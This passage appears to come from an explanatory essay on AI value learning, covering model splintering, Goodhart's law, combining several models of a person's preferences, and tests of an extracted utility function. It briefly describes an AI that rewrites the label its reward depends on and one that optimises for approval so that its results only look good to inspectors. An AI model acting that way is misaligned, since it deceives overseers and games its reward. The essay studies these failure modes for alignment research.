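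It may therefore be possible to match groups of concepts even when individual concepts can't be matched. But both studies compared descriptions of a single AI model, and matching an AI's concepts to Nora's could be much harder. A designer could also try to make the AI's concepts more human from the start. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024) reports that representations closer to people's helped AI agents learn human value judgements safely, in simple choice tasks covering ten aspects of value, such as honesty and fairness. Using more human-like concepts would make translation easier, but an AI restricted to human concepts would do badly wherever those concepts predict badly.

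### When a concept breaks down

Armstrong calls it *model splintering* when the concepts behind a goal break down. His examples in his AXRP interview range from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a change in basic physics. Some concepts have one clear successor and others have several. The everyday idea of "hot", for example, led both to the physicist's temperature and to the study of how heat feels. If Nora wants the hall to be warm, the AI should probably go by how heat feels. The ancient Greek idea of air as an element has hardly any successor.

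When a concept breaks down completely, Armstrong suggests going back to its connotations. His example is a preference for "natural" products. The word has no clear meaning in a world with very different ways of making things, but people who use it usually assume that natural products are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and these ideas apply more widely. The right replacement depends on the reason for the preference. Some people who oppose artificial genetic modification would accept the same plant if farmers had produced it by selective breeding. Others would refuse it because they are wary of any attempt to optimise nature. A fabric made by bacteria could be healthy and non-polluting without being traditional, so the AI would also need to know how much each connotation mattered to Nora.

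A simple experiment shows how an AI might notice the separation. The training pictures of smiling people have "happy" written on them, and those of unsmiling people have "sad". The AI's reward depends on the label. Once the AI learns to change the writing, the face and the word no longer go together, and the original pictures don't determine which of them the reward was for. Armstrong's company built a test in which a system must produce several candidates for what its reward could mean. He thinks getting the right candidate on the list is harder than choosing it, and he regards asking a person to choose as a stopgap for current systems.

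The candidates worth considering depend on what else the AI sees. If every training picture shows the same digit twice, one above the other, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the AI could also classify the picture by any single curve of either digit. Unlabelled pictures with different digits at the top and bottom would show the AI that the distinction between the two digits is the one that matters.

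The AI can also try to learn how Nora would want a concept extended. Demski prefers this to a general rule for matching models, because people often have to decide what to do when something they valued turns out not to exist, and they have views about good and bad ways to decide. Wentworth expects a general matching method to be possible, if it reports an error when it finds no match. The two ideas complement each other, since Nora's views about extending concepts matter most when the method fails.

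But her views may change as she thinks. Armstrong's favourite example of a successful extension is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Its writers did not intend that result, and many of them would probably have rejected it. An AI that asked them how to extend their principle would have received a narrower answer than the one most people now accept.

None of this does much to answer the reader who could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having a positive conscious experience. Armstrong replied that this is a symbol grounding problem, but that only moves the difficulty to an earlier step. To test whether a symbol refers to something, a researcher must be able to tell independently when that thing is present, and nobody can do that for consciousness in an unfamiliar machine. Its usual connotations, such as having a brain, avoiding injury and talking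 about feelings, might not occur together there. The reader suggested that people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, and that researchers should try to understand that process well enough to teach it to an AI. This seems to describe the task correctly, but the solution then depends on understanding how people do philosophy, which is also an unsolved problem.

### Predicting values from other values

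Many new situations don't require new concepts. For these, an AI can use de Font-Reaulx's proposed method, which derives a person's attitude to something new from their beliefs and other values. The method works even for strangers. For example, de Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. A music service can predict tastes from the choices of similar users, but that approach fails for events without precedent.

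The inference can also start from an action. If an AI sees a woman get a flu vaccination and infers that she wants to avoid flu, it can predict what she would think of a nasal spray that nobody has invented yet.

This works because the spray affects an outcome that Miriam already values. If the new technology turned her into a cyborg, the AI would first have to decide what she meant by "healthy".

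### Where models of a person agree

An AI can also try to recognise when it has gone too far from the situations in which Nora's judgements make sense, which Steiner calls their *domain of validity*. One could set this range for a model in advance, as physicists might say that Newton's mechanics is not valid above a tenth of the speed of light. Steiner prefers to compare many reasonable models of a person. The domain of validity is where the models roughly agree about the person's preferences, and an AI should trust them less as they begin to disagree.

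Two models can predict the same behaviour from Nora but attribute different values to her. A model on which she dances for the exercise and one on which she dances for the company may both predict what she does on Fridays, but only the first implies that a pill with all the benefits of exercise would be a good replacement for the dance.

Steiner uses this idea to restate Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. In value learning, the law is usually a warning that an AI pursuing an approximation of someone's true values will find situations where the two differ. This makes value learning look nearly hopeless, because the approximation always has some error. But Steiner doesn't think Nora has a single set of true values, so he describes the danger as one model of her diverging from other reasonable models. An AI can detect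 this by comparing the models, whereas it couldn't compare a model with true values that nobody can find.

The comparison works only if the models' errors differ. Suppose ten models of Nora were all trained on her rankings of pictures, and none of those pictures showed a hidden genocide. All ten could make the same error, such as treating mass killings as important only when they reach the news, and comparing the models would not reveal it.

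Someone also has to decide which models count as reasonable. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, illustrated this with the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps getting longer. Under one possible model, Filan wants a high bank balance until the record reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards. That model fits everything he has done so far. Armstrong answered that people's values don't generally reverse for no reason, and that people would say they didn't want theirs to. He would use facts like these to exclude such models or give them very little weight. That is sensible, but it is another normative assumption, and the domain of validity depends on it.

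### Ten models and a strange meal

Steiner illustrates the choice of a rule with ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a strange meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000. Suppose all ten rate an ordinary meal at 6. The strange meal's mean rating is (9 × 2 + 1,000)/10 = 101.8, so an AI that used the mean would serve it. Its median rating is 2, so an AI that used the median would serve the ordinary meal.

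The mean would be the right rule if exactly one of the models were true and each were equally likely to be that one. A one-in-ten chance of a meal worth 1,000 would then be an excellent gamble. Steiner rejects the mean because he sees the models as different ways of describing the same person, not as competing guesses about one fact. He doesn't want one description to produce an enormous score when other reasonable descriptions don't. He suggests giving more weight to pessimistic models, or penalising options on which the models disagree.

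The median does neither of these things. It ignores extreme ratings in both directions, as two further invented meals show:

| Meal | Ratings | Mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 from all ten | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Strange | 2 from nine, 1,000 from one | 101.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Possibly poisonous | 7 from nine, −1,000 from one | −93.7 | 7 | −1,000 |
| Promising | 10 from nine, 5 from one | 9.5 | 10 | 5 |

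Ranking the meals by their median rating puts the one that may be poisonous above the ordinary one. Ranking them by their lowest rating avoids that mistake but also puts the promising meal below the ordinary one, because one model rates it slightly lower. Penalising disagreement between the models can do better. If the AI subtracts half the standard deviation from the mean, the strange meal scores about −48, the poisonous one about −245 and the promising one 8.75, so only the promising meal beats the ordinary one.

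Armstrong suggested adding the logarithms of the scores as one example of a conservative rule. For positive ratings, this ranks meals in the same order as their geometric mean, which is about 3.7 for the strange meal, so the ordinary meal ranks higher. But the strange meal would rank higher again if the tenth model rated it above about 118,000. A dinner guest is unlikely to come across such a meal, but an AI searching billions of recipes for the highest score might well find one. Armstrong says that conservative combination is a placeholder and that it works badly when values are directly opposed. For example, a wish for human happiness is easy to combine with a wish for more paperclips, but not with a wish for suffering.

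### What caution costs

The promising meal is a small example of what a cautious AI would give up. Steiner accepts that some methods of keeping an AI within familiar situations would have serious drawbacks for anyone who wanted to "make renovations to the galaxy". A new medicine can also take patients into situations where models of their preferences disagree, for example by extending life to 200 years, but if the AI refused it, they would die at the usual age.

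Steiner thinks the loss is smaller than it looks. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he argues that the idea of human preferences stops working in the strange situations where models of people's preferences disagree, and that no indescribable heaven is hidden there. This is plausible for situations that an AI picks out *because* one model gives them an enormous score, but less convincing for changes that people gradually come to accept. Reasonable models of an eighteenth-century landowner might have disagreed about letting women vote, and a cautious AI would have advised against it.

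A commenter pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want advanced AI to invent things. If the hall closes and Nora's friends move away, she will be in an unfamiliar situation whether or not the AI acts. When no option lies inside the domain of validity, caution could still mean preferring changes that are slow or reversible, so that Nora can form judgements about the new situation before it becomes permanent.

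### Judging a finished extraction

If Nora has no true values to compare the result with, a researcher needs other ways to judge it. Steiner asks the designers of any method to state how it models people and why that way is good, and then to compare it with reasonable alternatives. He looks for methods that respond to a broad range of human values, let people influence how they are modelled, are cautious about moving the world into unfamiliar situations, and avoid obviously bad results.

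Existing ideas have only some of these properties. Careful human supervision can cover many values, but it fails when people don't understand what the AI is doing. Limits on an AI's side effects make it cautious, but they don't stop it from doing harm in familiar situations. An AI that imitated human reasoning would do fairly well on all four properties, though Steiner worries that it might stop being human-like if designers made it much faster or more capable.

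Armstrong concentrates on avoiding disaster. He suggests that designers write down a few general criteria and check the finished utility function against them, or have an AI do so. They could also run the procedure in complicated simulated environments and see whether the results match their expectations. As a last precaution, they could let a person examine the outcome and reject it if necessary.

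Armstrong also gives an argument for optimism. If an AI considered ending all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful, people could easily see that most people's judgements would not support this, so a very intelligent AI should see it too. A reader objected that Armstrong's procedure builds the utility function separately from the AI, so the AI's intelligence can't be a reason to trust the procedure. Armstrong replied that the AI would be estimating what the ideal procedure would produce, and would use its intelligence to avoid obviously wrong estimates. This answers the reader if the ideal procedure is a good definition of what people want and the designers have managed to make the AI aim at it, but the AI's intelligence doesn't guarantee either condition.

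All these tests work best for disasters that people can recognise. A person who examines the final outcome sees only part of it, as Wentworth did with his pictures, and an AI that had optimised for approval could produce a world that looked good in every part the person examined. Simulations can help because their designers know everything in them. The designers could hide a harm that the simulated person would hate but never notice, and check whether the extracted values still ranked that world lower. But they can only hide harms they have thought of.

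The tests also bring in the designers' own values. A designer who rejected an accurate extraction because Nora was cruel would be replacing some of her values with the designer's. Armstrong thinks this may sometimes be unavoidable, since most people have never thought about how anyone should combine their preferences. But he wants designers to recognise when they are overruling the person.
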